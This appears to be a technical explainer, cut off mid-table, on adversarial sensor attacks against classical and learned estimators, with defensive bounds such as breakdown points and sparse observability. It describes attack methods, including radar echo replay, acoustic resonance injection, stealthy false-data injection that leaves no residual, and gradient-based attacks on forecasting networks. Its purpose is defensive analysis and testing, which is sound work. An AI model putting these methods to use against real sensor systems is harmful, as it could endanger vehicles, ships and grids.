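# Adversarial sensor attacks on learned estimators: how damage grows with the number of compromised sensors, and what protection costs when there is no attack

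## Sensors, estimators and the attacker

An estimator is a rule that turns sensor readings into an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the position of a vehicle, the state of a power grid or tomorrow's weather. Most such systems combine readings from many sensors into one estimate because the errors of separate sensors partly cancel. Engineers call this step fusion. In an adversarial sensor attack, an attacker controls some of the readings and chooses the values that push the estimate furthest from the truth. How far the estimate moves depends on how many sensors the attacker controls, on the estimator, and on any protection around it. Protection can also make the estimate slightly worse when there is no attack, because a rule that discards suspicious readings will sometimes discard good ones.

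A simple case makes most of this concrete. Suppose N sensors each report the position y of a vehicle along a road. Sensor i reports

x_i = y + n_i,

where n_i is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent from one sensor to the next. The obvious estimator is the average of the readings, and its error is the average of the noises. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the noises has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The square root of that, σ/√N, is the standard error of the average. With 50 sensors, each with a noise of one metre, it comes to about 14 centimetres.

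Now let an attacker add an amount a to k of the readings. The average moves by ka/N. Buying more sensors shrinks the noise, but it does nothing about this shift if k grows in proportion: an attacker who holds a fifth of the sensors moves the average by a/5 whether there are 50 of them or 5,000. And if nothing limits a, one compromised sensor is enough to move the average anywhere. (The median, the middle reading, has a breakdown point of one half, meaning that its error stays bounded as long as the attacker holds fewer than half of the sensors.)

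### When the rule comes from data

In this example, an engineer can model a valid reading as the true position plus noise of a known spread. Classical tracking methods rest on explicit models of the same kind. The Kalman filter, for instance, predicts the next position from an equation of motion and corrects the prediction with each new reading. A learned estimator uses a rule that machine learning fits to data, so there is no written model to check a reading against. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, point out that defences which exploit a known model of the sensor data do not carry over to learned estimators.

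The training data can partly stand in for the missing formula. They normally contain no attacks, and Fang and colleagues think it impossible to collect data that represent every attack accurately, so a defender has to recognise attacks as departures from normal readings. This leaves at least two gaps. First, an attacker can replay a recording of an ordinary journey while the vehicle is on a different one, and the readings will look valid. Second, training constrains the estimator's output only for combinations of readings that resemble the data. The output may be badly wrong for combinations that uncompromised sensors would never produce, and an attacker who has the model can search for such combinations by following its gradients.

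### How a reading comes under an attacker's control

An attacker can control a sensor's reading by sending it a false signal. A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a delay θ and the pulse travels at speed c, the object is at distance cθ/2. Fang and colleagues describe an attacker who receives the pulse, stores it in a digital memory and plays it back with an extra delay τ of the attacker's choosing. This increases the reported distance by cτ/2, so one extra microsecond adds 150 metres. Similar attacks work on lidar, sonar and satellite navigation. The equipment can be inexpensive. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) lists one such attack on car radar that used a replica radar chip and a microcontroller board. Jamming drowns out the echo with noise, which may leave the system without a reading but does not let the attacker choose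 one.

Attackers can also interfere with a sensor's hardware, using signals it was never meant to pick up. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these weaknesses and their physical causes. Small gyroscopes and accelerometers contain moving parts with a resonant frequency. Sound close to that frequency makes those parts vibrate, so the sensor reports motion that isn't there. Wires inside a sensor act as aerials for radio interference. Lasers have injected false commands into microphones from 25 metres away. Such attacks are often difficult in practice. The longest range the survey records for sound attacks on motion and other non-acoustic sensors is 7.7 metres, and the attacker must first know the resonant frequency.

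The attacker may instead leave the sensor alone and change its data on the way to the estimator. The IEEE AESS talk abstract *Cyber Attacks on Internet of Things Sensor Systems for Inference* makes the same distinction, between data entering a sensor and data communicated from it. The distinction hardly matters once a reading reaches the estimator, but it does affect how many readings go wrong together.

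One attack can often compromise many sensors at once, so the attacker's effort need not grow in proportion to k. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) searched the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025 for motion that no ship could make. On 21 January 2025, the reported track of a bulk carrier, the *Charmous*, jumped onto a straight line running north-east from Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The false tracks ran along the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the one that the container ship *MSC Antonia* reported before it ran aground in the Red Sea that May.

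Raymaker and colleagues worked from reported positions and had no recording of the radio signal, so the common transmitter is an inference. The inference is strong because a dozen unrelated receivers are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. Interference can affect many more receivers than that. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites a count by the shipping intelligence firm Windward of more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026, at the start of the Iran war, though that figure includes both false positions and plain jamming.

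These receivers were on different ships, but if one vehicle carried N satellite receivers, the same transmitter could take k from zero to N in a single step. A software flaw shared by all the sensors can have the same effect without a radio transmitter. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Güralp Systems FMUS Series and MIN Series Devices (Update A)*, a warning about a line of seismic monitors and digitisers. All versions expose a command line that requires no password, through which an attacker could manipulate the data. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw, but anyone who can reach one of these devices over a network can probably reach the others too.

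Electrical interference that travels along cables behaves similarly. Xiao and colleagues rate redundant sensors as ineffective against it, because the injected signal can spread to all of them. But they note that different types of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, which makes it hard to attack several at once with sound. Protection therefore depends less on the number of sensors than on the number of separate ways they can fail. If 50 sensors come in five models of ten each, a flaw in one model can let an attacker compromise ten sensors, so k = 10.

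### What a threat model has to fix

A threat model states what the attacker can do. In one possible threat model for the running example, the attacker picks a set of at most k sensors at each time step and replaces each of their readings x_i with x_i + a_i, where the size of a_i is at most ε. The limits k and ε make up the attack budget.

Many defences assume a limit on k, such as fewer than half of the sensors, and can fail badly when k exceeds it. Because one cause can easily reach many sensors, Fang and colleagues assume no limit. The damage depends on k alone only if all sensors count equally. If the estimator gives sensor i a weight w_i, the estimate moves by the sum of w_i·a_i, so a sensible attacker targets the sensors with the largest weights. Xiao and colleagues cite a self-driving system that fuses satellite positioning, lidar and inertial sensors. When the other two are very uncertain,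 satellite positioning dominates, and spoofing it can take over the result. Fusion can also suppress an injected error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, stress that such an error does harm only if it survives fusion and the later stages of the system.

Under the strongest assumption, the attacker can set a compromised reading to any value, so ε, the limit on the size of the change, is infinite. A replayed radar echo comes close to that. Other physical attacks fall well short of it, and Zhang and colleagues grade them by how precisely the attacker controls the error and whether it appears in every frame or only occasionally. They report that faking an object less than five metres from a modern lidar remains difficult. A finite ε suits these attacks, as well as an attacker who keeps changes small to avoid raising an alarm.

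The set of compromised sensors may stay fixed or vary over time. If it is fixed, a defender can keep a record of each sensor and stop trusting the bad ones. This doesn't work if the attacker can switch sensors at every step, because a sensor's past readings are then no evidence of whether it is compromised now. Fang and colleagues allow the set, the values and the number of compromised sensors all to change at every step, although they hold the number constant in their experiments. Letting the set change this often is generous to the attacker, since a roadside transmitter would presumably affect the same receivers for as long as the vehicle stays in range.

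Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses the common terms for this. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and any protection. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and watch the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the fitted parameters.

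The sensor attacks discussed here target an estimator already in operation. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks evasion and distinguish them from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training. Poisoning changes the estimator itself, while a sensor attack changes only its inputs. A sensor attack could also lead to poisoning if operators retrain the estimator on readings logged from a compromised sensor. But the two call for different defences, and analyses of sensor attacks usually assume clean training data.

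### Measuring the damage

Let y_1, …, y_m be the true positions over m time steps and ŷ_1, …, ŷ_m the estimates. The mean squared error is

MSE = E[(1/m) Σ (ŷ_j − y_j)²],

where E is the average over the random noise. Its square root, the root mean square error, is in the same units as the position. The nominal error is the value of this measure when no sensor is under attack. The worst-case error is the largest value that any attack within the budget can produce. It can never be smaller than the nominal error, because leaving every reading alone is also within the budget.

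Take the average of 50 sensors with σ = 1 metre again, where the nominal error is 0.14 metres. An attacker who adds ε to each of k readings raises the root mean square error to √(σ²/N + (kε/N)²). With ε = 5 metres and one sensor this is 0.17 metres, which is barely noticeable. With ten sensors it is 1.01 metres, about seven times the nominal error and slightly worse than using a single honest sensor. (An attacker who could also see the noise would do a little better still, by pushing in whichever direction the average already errs.)

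Fang and colleagues' benchmark for the best that protection could achieve is an imaginary estimator that knows which sensors the attacker holds and ignores them. If the attacker picked those sensors at random, this estimator's error in the running example is σ/√(N − k). Losing 40 of 50 sensors therefore multiplies the error by √5, or about 2.2, even if the defender identifies every one of them.

Researchers often compare errors across quantities of different sizes using a normalised root mean square error (NRMSE), usually the root mean square error divided by a typical size of the true quantity, such as its mean or range. Fang and colleagues instead divide the MSE by the mean of |y_j| and then take the square root. Their result depends on the units, so it would change if position were measured in kilometres instead of metres. Their figures can therefore be compared with one another but not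 with an NRMSE from elsewhere. Multiplying them by the square root of the mean of |y_j| converts them back to root mean square errors. For 50 unattacked sensors with σ = 0.01, they report an NRMSE of 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, which converts to σ/√N = 0.00141 if the mean of |y_j| is about 3,950. The same constant fits their benchmark results with 40, 20, 10 and 5 honest sensors left.

### Why designers assume a fully informed attacker

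Few real attackers know everything about their target. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong and describe black-box attacks as the most practical. They justify studying white-box attacks mainly as a way to test systems, and the defences added to them, against the worst case. If the worst-case error within a budget is tolerable, so is the error from any other attack within that budget, whatever the attacker knows. A defence that works only while its details stay secret offers no such assurance, and such secrets are hard to keep. Xiao and colleagues note that most studies of sensor attacks let the attacker learn about the target beforehand from an identical device or published documentation.

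An attacker who knows how the protection works can also do much more damage. Fang and colleagues tested a threshold check, which discards any reading too far from a predicted value, with 40 of 50 sensors compromised at random. An attacker who knew nothing of the check replaced the readings with those of other plausible journeys. The check removed them, and the NRMSE was 5.03 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the benchmark's. An attacker who knew the check placed every false reading just inside the limit, and the NRMSE rose to 5.69 × 10⁻⁴, about 11 times as much. In terms of position, the error rose from roughly 0.3σ to 3.6σ. A designer who ran only the first test would have thought the protection nearly perfect, even though an informed attacker could make 50 sensors perform several times worse than one.

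This assumption can be relied on too heavily. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour the attack, which can make it seem more practical than it is. A worst-case error is best read as an upper bound on the damage within the stated budget. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to cause that much damage, and a designer also needs some idea of that likelihood when deciding how much everyday accuracy to give up for protection.

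## How many compromised sensors can be detected or corrected

The simplest protection for the 50 position sensors is to report the median of their readings instead of the average. The median has a breakdown point of one half. As long as more than half of the sensors are uncompromised, the median lies between the lowest and highest uncompromised readings. If it were above the highest, more than half of all the readings would be below it, which is impossible for a median.

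An attacker with fewer than half of the sensors can still influence where in the honest range the median falls. For large N and Gaussian noise the worst shift is easy to work out. The attacker sets all k false readings far too high. Half of the N readings must lie below the new median, and all of those are honest, so the median lands at the point that exceeds a fraction (N/2)/(N − k) of the honest readings. If Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u, the shift is

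σ · Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − k/N))).

This formula assumes the attacker picks the sensors before seeing their noise. An attacker who sees all the readings first can take over k of the low ones and raise them, which increases the shift to σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + k/N).

| Share compromised | Median, sensors picked in advance | Median, sensors picked after seeing the noise | Average, false readings 5σ too high |
|---|---|---|---|
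| 2% | 0.03σ | 0.05σ | 0.10σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.52σ | 1.00σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ | 2.00σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 2.33σ | 2.45σ |

The figures for the median hold however large the false readings are, but those for the average would double if the attacker doubled the change. For both, the number of compromised sensors matters only as a share of the total, k/N.

The median is somewhat less accurate than the average when there is no attack. For Gaussian noise, its standard error is about √(π/2) · σ/√N, or 25% higher than the average's. With 50 sensors and a noise standard deviation of one metre, the standard error is 17.7 centimetres for the median and 14.1 centimetres for the average. Averaging only 32 of the sensors would be about as accurate as taking the median of all 50.

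In *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks*, Han, Mo and Xie (2016) study a compromise between the average and the median. Their estimator picks the value with the smallest total penalty. Each reading's penalty is the square of its distance from the estimate up to a cutoff, and grows linearly beyond it. A very large cutoff gives the average and a very small one gives the median. They prove that the damage stays bounded if 2k < N and can be unbounded if 2k > N. Each reading has a limited pull on the estimate, so a majority of uncompromised sensors can always balance the rest. In the running example, a cutoff of 1.345σ (a common choice in robust statistics) gives a standard error only about 3% above the average's. With 20% of the sensors compromised, the estimate shifts by 0.42σ, compared with 0.32σ for the median. This looks like a good compromise unless the attacker is likely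 to control close to half of the sensors.

For positions in two or three dimensions, *Convex Optimization Based State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2015) suggests the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the readings.

### Why half is the limit

No estimator, learned or otherwise, can keep its error bounded against an attacker who holds half of these sensors. Suppose the attacker holds 25 of the 50, and compare two situations:

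- The vehicle is at position 0. Sensors 1 to 25 are honest, and the attacker makes sensors 26 to 50 report what they would report if the vehicle were at D.
- The vehicle is at position D. Sensors 26 to 50 are honest, and the attacker makes sensors 1 to 25 report what they would report if the vehicle were at 0.

The readings have the same distribution in both situations, so the estimate ŷ does too. Its error is |ŷ| in the first and |ŷ − D| in the second. These always add up to at least D, so the average error is at least D/2 in one of the two situations. The attacker can make D as large as they like. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works.

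On a road of length L, D cannot exceed L and the bound becomes L/2. An estimator can achieve that by ignoring the sensors and always reporting the midpoint of the road. *Robust estimation in the presence of integrity attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2013) proves a general version of this for a single unknown number and an attacker who knows the true value and every reading. When k ≥ N/2, the minimax estimator, which has the smallest worst-case mean squared error, ignores all the readings and uses only what the designer knew beforehand. Mo and Sinopoli's later paper, *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, extends the analysis from squared error to a worst-case expected cost.

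Han and colleagues point out that an estimator that always outputs zero would count as robust under their definition, so a bounded error is not enough to make an estimator useful. They also want the estimate to move by u whenever every reading moves by u, which rules out the zero estimator.

### Sensors that measure different parts of a moving state

Most systems have several kinds of sensors, and the quantity being estimated changes over time. In the standard model, the state z(t) is a list of the d numbers to be estimated, such as position and speed. It evolves as z(t+1) = A z(t), where A is a known matrix. Sensor i reports x_i(t) = c_i z(t), plus noise and any change made by an attacker, where the row of numbers c_i describes what the sensor measures.

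A set of sensors makes the state observable if their honest, noise-free readings over d steps determine it. The set fails if some non-zero state v would make all of these readings zero, because any state z would then produce the same readings as z + v.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if removing any s sensors leaves the state observable. They prove that, when readings are noise-free, an estimator can recover the state exactly despite any k compromised sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

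To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that after some 2k sensors are removed, the remaining sensors cannot measure some nonzero vector v. Their readings are then the same for the states z and z + v. Split the 2k sensors into two groups of k. If the true state is z, the attacker can make the first group report what it would report for z + v. If the true state is z + v, the attacker can make the second group report what it would report for z. Both cases produce the same readings from all the sensors, so no estimator can determine which state is the true one.

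The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states could each explain the readings with at most k of them false. At least N − 2k sensors would then give true readings under both states. If the state is observable from those sensors, the two states must be the same. With identical sensors, this only requires that at least one sensor remain after removing 2k, which again gives 2k < N.

The limit can be much lower than half when the sensors differ. Take a vehicle moving at constant speed, with position p and speed v:

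p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = v(t).

A vehicle with three position sensors and ten speed sensors can correct one compromised sensor but not two. Its state is observable from a single position sensor, because the difference between two successive positions gives the speed, but not from speed sensors alone, because they don't measure where the vehicle started. To correct k compromised sensors, the estimator needs the state to remain observable after any 2k sensors are removed. With k = 1, removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor. With k = 2, removing four can leave none. For example, if an attacker makes two position sensors read 100 metres too far ahead, the readings also fit a vehicle that really is 100 metres ahead and has one faulty position sensor. A majority rule would accept the false position and discard the only correct position sensor. If only the number of sensors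 mattered, the system could correct up to six compromised sensors out of 13.

### Why detection needs less redundancy than correction

In that example the defender could still tell that something was wrong, because the three position sensors disagreed. The same difference between detecting and correcting errors appears in codes for sending data. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The Hamming distance between these two codewords, the number of places where they differ, is three. One or two flipped bits never turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors, but it can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 110, the receiver will wrongly correct it to 111, the nearest codeword.

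*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) applies this to sensors by treating each sensor's readings over d steps as a single symbol. Each possible state then produces a codeword of N symbols, one per sensor. If s is the largest number for which the system is s-sparse observable, the codewords of two different states differ in at least s + 1 symbols. A defender can therefore detect up to s compromised sensors, and can correct the readings of k compromised sensors if 2k ≤ s.

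Their example has five sensors and s = 3, so the defender can detect three compromised sensors but correct only one. Two possible states produce the same readings at sensor 1 and different readings at the other four. If sensors 2 and 3 fit the first state while sensors 4 and 5 fit the second, the defender can't tell which pair is compromised.

To avoid detection, an attacker must produce a complete set of readings that fits some false state. To prevent correction, the attacker needs to change only about half as many readings. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, derive the same factor of two. If the state stays observable after removing any 2k sensors, a defender can detect 2k compromised sensors and correct k. When the sensors also have noise of limited size, an attack may be small enough to pass as noise, but they prove that any attack that passes their residual test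 can cause only a limited error.

Mishra and colleagues note that the coding argument also covers noise-free non-linear systems, so the limit applies to learned estimators of such systems. A learned estimator may not reach the limit, however, because correction requires finding a state that fits at least N − k of the sensors, and there is little reason to expect training on attack-free data to produce a network that does this.

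### Attacks that leave no residual

An attacker who controls enough sensors can avoid detection completely. They choose a displacement v of the state and add c_i Aᵗ v to the reading of sensor i at each time t. The readings then exactly match those of a system that started at z + v. An estimator that fits the system's equations to these readings will return the false state, and every residual will be as small as it would be without an attack.

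The same attack works on a single snapshot. Operators of a power grid might model the readings as x = Hz, where the matrix H describes the network. If the attacker adds Hv to the readings, the least-squares estimate moves by v and the residuals do not change. Han and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with showing that such an attack can go unnoticed. Han and colleagues also describe "framing" attacks, in which false readings cause the bad-data check to discard an uncompromised sensor that the network needs for observability, which makes a stealthy attack possible.

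The attacker needs to control every sensor whose readings v would change. The security index is the smallest number of sensors that any non-zero v affects. If s is the largest number for which the system is s-sparse observable, the index is s + 1. Lee and colleagues show that checking the eigenvectors of A is enough. These are the patterns that the system's motion only multiplies by a number λ at each step. The index is the smallest number of sensors with c_i v ≠ 0 for any eigenvector v. In the vehicle example, the relevant eigenvector is a constant offset in position, which affects the three position sensors and none of the speed sensors, so the index is 3.

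The index helps in deciding where to put a new sensor and which sensor to protect. A fourth position sensor would raise the index to 4, while an eleventh speed sensor would leave it at 3. Lee and colleagues simulate three rotating masses connected in a row by flexible links. Three sensors measure the angles of the masses, and two measure the differences between neighbouring angles. The index is 3, because rotating all the masses by the same amount changes the three angles but neither difference. When the simulated attacker falsified the first sensor after two seconds, the estimate continued to follow the true state.

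Suppose the designer of this system could secure one angle sensor against any attack. Applying the index formula to the system shows that the choice matters:

- **The middle mass:** A false common rotation would now conflict with the secured sensor. But the outer masses can vibrate in opposite directions while the middle one stays still, and an attacker could imitate this using the other four sensors. The index rises only to 4.
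- **Either outer mass:** Every pattern of motion in this system moves the outer masses, so no attack on the other sensors can avoid leaving a residual.

### How large the error can be when readings are noisy

Exact recovery is impossible with noisy readings, so Mo and Murray (2015), in *Multi-dimensional state estimation in adversarial environment*, study the worst-case error over all attacks and all possible sensor noises. If the state is not observable after removing some set of 2k sensors, this error is infinite for every estimator. Otherwise, solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, gives the optimal estimate.

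The condition is weaker for a system that evolves over time. A set of sensors makes the state detectable if any part of the state that they cannot measure dies away on its own. (This is unrelated to detecting attacks.) Nakahira and Mo (2015), in *Dynamic state estimation in the presence of compromised sensory data*, prove that if removing some set of 2k sensors makes the state undetectable, some combination of noise and attack makes the error unbounded. If the state stays detectable whichever 2k sensors are removed, they construct an estimator with a bounded error.

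The vibration in the three-mass system shows the difference between the two conditions. An attacker who imitates this vibration must make the false one fade at the same rate as a real one to leave no residual, so securing the middle sensor is enough to keep the error bounded. In the extreme case, everything in a system dies away by itself, and the error stays bounded even if every sensor is compromised because the designer can ignore the sensors. The bound could still be too large to be useful.

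Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator*, extend the result to several ways of measuring noise and error. Their estimator works as follows:

1. It runs a separate local estimator for every subset of N − k sensors.
2. It discards a local estimator permanently if its accumulated residual exceeds what noise alone could produce.
3. When the error measure is the largest error at any time, it takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest surviving estimates of each state variable.

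At least one subset contains only honest sensors, and it survives. Any other surviving subset shares at least N − 2k sensors with it. Both subsets' estimates have to fit the readings of those shared sensors, and the state is detectable from them, so the difference between the estimates is bounded. If D is a bound on this difference, the midpoint of the surviving estimates is at most D/2 from the honest estimate. The total error is therefore at most the honest estimator's worst error plus D/2. When both noise and error are measured by their total energy over time, the estimator averages the surviving estimates instead. The D term then has a factor of √(½ log M), where M is the number of subsets, which is about 3.4 for ten billion subsets.

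Mishra and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for Gaussian noise. Over a long enough time window, and with high probability, their estimator's mean squared error exceeds that of a Kalman filter using the worst set of N − k honest sensors by at most an arbitrarily small amount. No estimator can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker could set all k compromised readings to zero. Even if the compromised sensors were identified, only the other N − k would then provide any information.

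The conference version, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues' *Secure State Estimation* (2015), first proves this for a state that is a single number, with at least 2k + 1 sensors. The algorithm runs a Kalman filter on each subset of N − k sensors. It accepts a subset if the mean squared residual of every sensor in it is close to P + σ², where P is the filter's mean squared error without an attack. An accepted subset may include compromised sensors, but it must include at least one honest one. The honest sensor's residual is the estimate's error plus the sensor's own noise, and the two are independent because the filter makes each prediction before the reading arrives. Over a long window, the mean squared residual is therefore close to the mean squared error plus σ², so the mean squared error of an accepted subset cannot be much above P.

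This is much better than the median. With 20 of 50 identical sensors compromised, the guarantee is at most σ/√30, or 0.18σ, while the attacker can shift the median by 0.97σ. The median uses readings from one moment, whereas the test can accumulate evidence of a small bias over many steps. But the test assumes that the same sensors are compromised throughout and that the designer knows the noise variance. The guarantee also covers only the average error over the window, which a brief large error might barely raise. That is a problem for a vehicle that needs to know its current position.

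### The cost of searching over subsets

Testing every subset of sensors soon becomes impractical. With 50 sensors and k = 10, there are about ten billion subsets of 40. Secure state estimation is NP-hard (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019, *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*), so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

A guided search can avoid testing every subset of sensors. Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to propose which sensors are compromised, then test the rest. If the test fails, the algorithm looks for a small group of sensors that must include a compromised one and rules out every proposal that treats the whole group as uncompromised. With 15 sensors, five of them compromised, this search was about ten times faster than trying the subsets one by one. However, the experiment first ran a Kalman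 filter for all 3,003 subsets and compared only the search times, so the search did not reduce the computation spent on filtering.

Lee and colleagues avoid running so many filters by giving each sensor one partial estimator, which requires memory proportional to N. Their search generates candidate states by leaving out r sensors at a time, where r can be any number from k to 2k. With 50 sensors and k = 24, choosing r = 48 gives 1,225 candidates, while r = 24 gives about 10¹⁴. With k = 10, the best choice is r = 10, which still gives about ten billion. The estimator runs the search only when its current set of trusted sensors fails a check, so it needs little computation during normal operation.

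The problem is easier when each unstable eigenvalue of A has only one eigenvector, up to scaling. *Efficient Secure State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attack* (Li and Mo, 2021) gives an estimator for such systems that is resilient whenever the state stays detectable after removing any 2k sensors. If every eigenvalue has this property, the security index is also easy to find, because there are at most d patterns to check. The problem is harder for a snapshot because the state does not change, so every possible displacement counts as an eigenvector.

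Many of these estimators also need the designer to choose k in advance. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) acknowledges that the actual number of compromised sensors may be higher or lower, and that it is difficult to design an estimator that performs well in both cases. A trimmed average, which discards the k highest and k lowest readings and averages the rest, becomes less accurate without an attack as k grows. For large N and Gaussian noise, trimming for 10% compromised sensors raises the standard error by about 3% over a plain average, and trimming for 20% raises it by about 7%. Trimming for almost half gives the median, which has a standard error about 25% higher.

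### What the limits assume

The limit of one half assumes that the attacker could have compromised any of the sensors. If the attacker could not reach one position sensor, the defender could rule out any explanation that conflicts with its reading, however many others were compromised. The defender could always use that sensor alone, although the error would then be σ instead of σ/√N.

It also assumes that the estimator has no reliable information from earlier. If the defender knows where the vehicle was a second ago and how fast it can travel, both explanations must place it somewhere it could have reached in that second. The threshold check that Fang and colleagues tested with 40 of 50 sensors compromised gets around the half limit by comparing each reading with a prediction. But earlier information helps less against a patient attacker. A false position that moves away from the true one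 at a plausible one metre per second will be 100 metres off after 100 seconds, and an estimator that trusts its own previous outputs may follow it the whole way.

The proof also lets the attacker change a reading by any amount. If each change is at most ε, the two positions in the proof can be at most ε apart, and an attacker who controls half of the sensors can force an error of ε/2. The plain average does no worse than this, apart from noise, because shifting half of the readings by ε moves the average by ε/2. Against an attacker who can make only small changes, the median may therefore add very little protection over the average, and its error is 25% larger when there is no attack.

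## How a worst-case attack on a learned estimator is computed

The limits on detection and correction hold for every estimator, but they don't give the damage that a particular learned estimator would suffer within a given attack budget. To find that, an attacker has to search for the most harmful readings, and so does a designer who wants to test the system. Let f be the estimator, x the N honest readings, y the true value and a the list of changes to the readings. The problem is to maximise

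ℓ(f(x + a), y),

where at most k of the changes a_i are non-zero and none is larger than ε. Here ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The attacker has to decide which k sensors to alter and what those sensors should report.

Both decisions are easy for a weighted average with fixed weights. The attacker alters the k sensors with the largest weights, each by the full ε in the same direction. Suppose that five of the 50 position sensors have a third of the noise of the other 45. The most accurate weighted average gives each of those five a weight of 1/10 and each of the others 1/90. If the attacker can change ten readings by 5 metres each, the best choice of ten sensors moves the estimate by 2.8 metres, compared with an average of 1 metre for ten sensors picked at random.

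A learned estimator usually doesn't give each sensor's reading a fixed weight. The effect of changing one reading depends on the other readings, so the attacker has to search for the most damaging changes.

### Finding the values to report

Suppose first that the attacker already controls a particular set of k sensors. A trained neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so a single backward pass gives the gradient, which contains one number g_i per reading that measures how fast the error rises as that reading increases. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the k readings so that the error increases, while the network's parameters stay fixed. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the parameters and reduce the error.

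The simplest attack computes the gradient once and changes every compromised reading by ε in the direction that raises the error. For a weighted average this is optimal. For a network the gradient changes as the readings change, so most attacks take smaller steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs when an attacker uses it to increase the error:

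1. Compute the gradient at the current readings.
2. Move each compromised reading a small step in the direction that raises the error.
3. Cut back any total change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

The attacker may not know the true value y, and if the estimator is a forecaster, nobody knows it yet. Attackers commonly replace y with the model's forecast from unattacked inputs and push the output away from that. An attacker who wants a particular false output can instead minimise the distance between the output and that target.

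Some systems have no usable gradient. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) wanted to alter the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. A non-differentiable, rule-based program extracts these tracks from the forecasts of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the program and followed the network's gradient. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. On a simulated power grid, they used an evolution strategy, which varies a population of candidate attacks and keeps the most effective ones.

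### Choosing which sensors to alter

Gradients help less with choosing the sensors, because a sensor is either compromised or not, with nothing in between. With 325 sensors and k = 32, there are about 10⁴⁴ possible sets, and each needs its own search for the best values, so attackers use shortcuts instead of trying every set.

Choosing the k sensors at random takes almost no computation and gives a baseline. Gradient ranking takes only slightly more. It computes the gradient for all N sensors and picks the k with the largest values. Greedy selection adds one sensor at a time. At each stage it tries every remaining sensor, searches for the most damaging values with that sensor included, and keeps the sensor that allows the most damage. Choosing 32 of 325 sensors this way takes about 9,900 searches.

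The extra work lets greedy selection account for overlap between sensors. Two neighbouring road sensors may both have large gradients, but compromising both may do little more damage than compromising one. Ranking sensors by gradient would miss this. If each new sensor adds less damage the more sensors the attacker already holds, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the damage of the best possible set.

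That condition can fail badly when an estimator compares sensors with one another. Suppose an estimate is 0.9 times the median of three sensors plus 0.1 times a fourth, the noise is much smaller than ε, and k = 2. Altering any one of the first three barely moves their median, so greedy selection starts with the fourth sensor. The estimate then moves by only about 0.1ε in total, whichever sensor is added next. Altering two of the first three would have moved it by 0.9ε. Gradient ranking does no better, because it picks the sensor with the middle reading of the three and then the fourth sensor, since the other two have a gradient of zero. A network trained on redundant sensors may learn similar comparisons, so these shortcuts could miss its worst weaknesses.

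### Attacks on traffic forecasts

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) tested several ways of choosing which sensors to attack. Their main data were traffic speeds recorded every five minutes by 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The forecasting models link sensors in a graph if they are close together or behave alike. Each model predicts speeds up to an hour ahead from the last hour of readings. It passes information along the links, so a false reading at one sensor can spoil the forecasts for its neighbours. In one test with 10% of the sensors altered, forecast accuracy fell by 60% at the altered sensors during the morning peak and by up to 47% at neighbouring ones.

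To rank the sensors, Liu and colleagues first ran a gradient attack on all of them. They averaged the gradients over a batch of examples, set the negative ones to zero, and chose the sensors with the largest values. Zeroing the negative gradients discards some information, since a negative gradient marks a reading that the attacker should lower. They re-ranked the sensors at each time step, so the compromised set could change as traffic changed. The attacker had the model but not the future speeds, so used the model's forecast plus a little random noise in their place.

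They compared this ranking with random selection and with three measures of a sensor's place in the graph: its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and PageRank, which scores a sensor by the links that lead to it. The table gives the mean absolute error of the speed forecasts when 10% of the sensors are altered.

| Forecasting model | No attack | Random selection | Best graph measure | Gradient ranking |
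|---|---|---|---|---|
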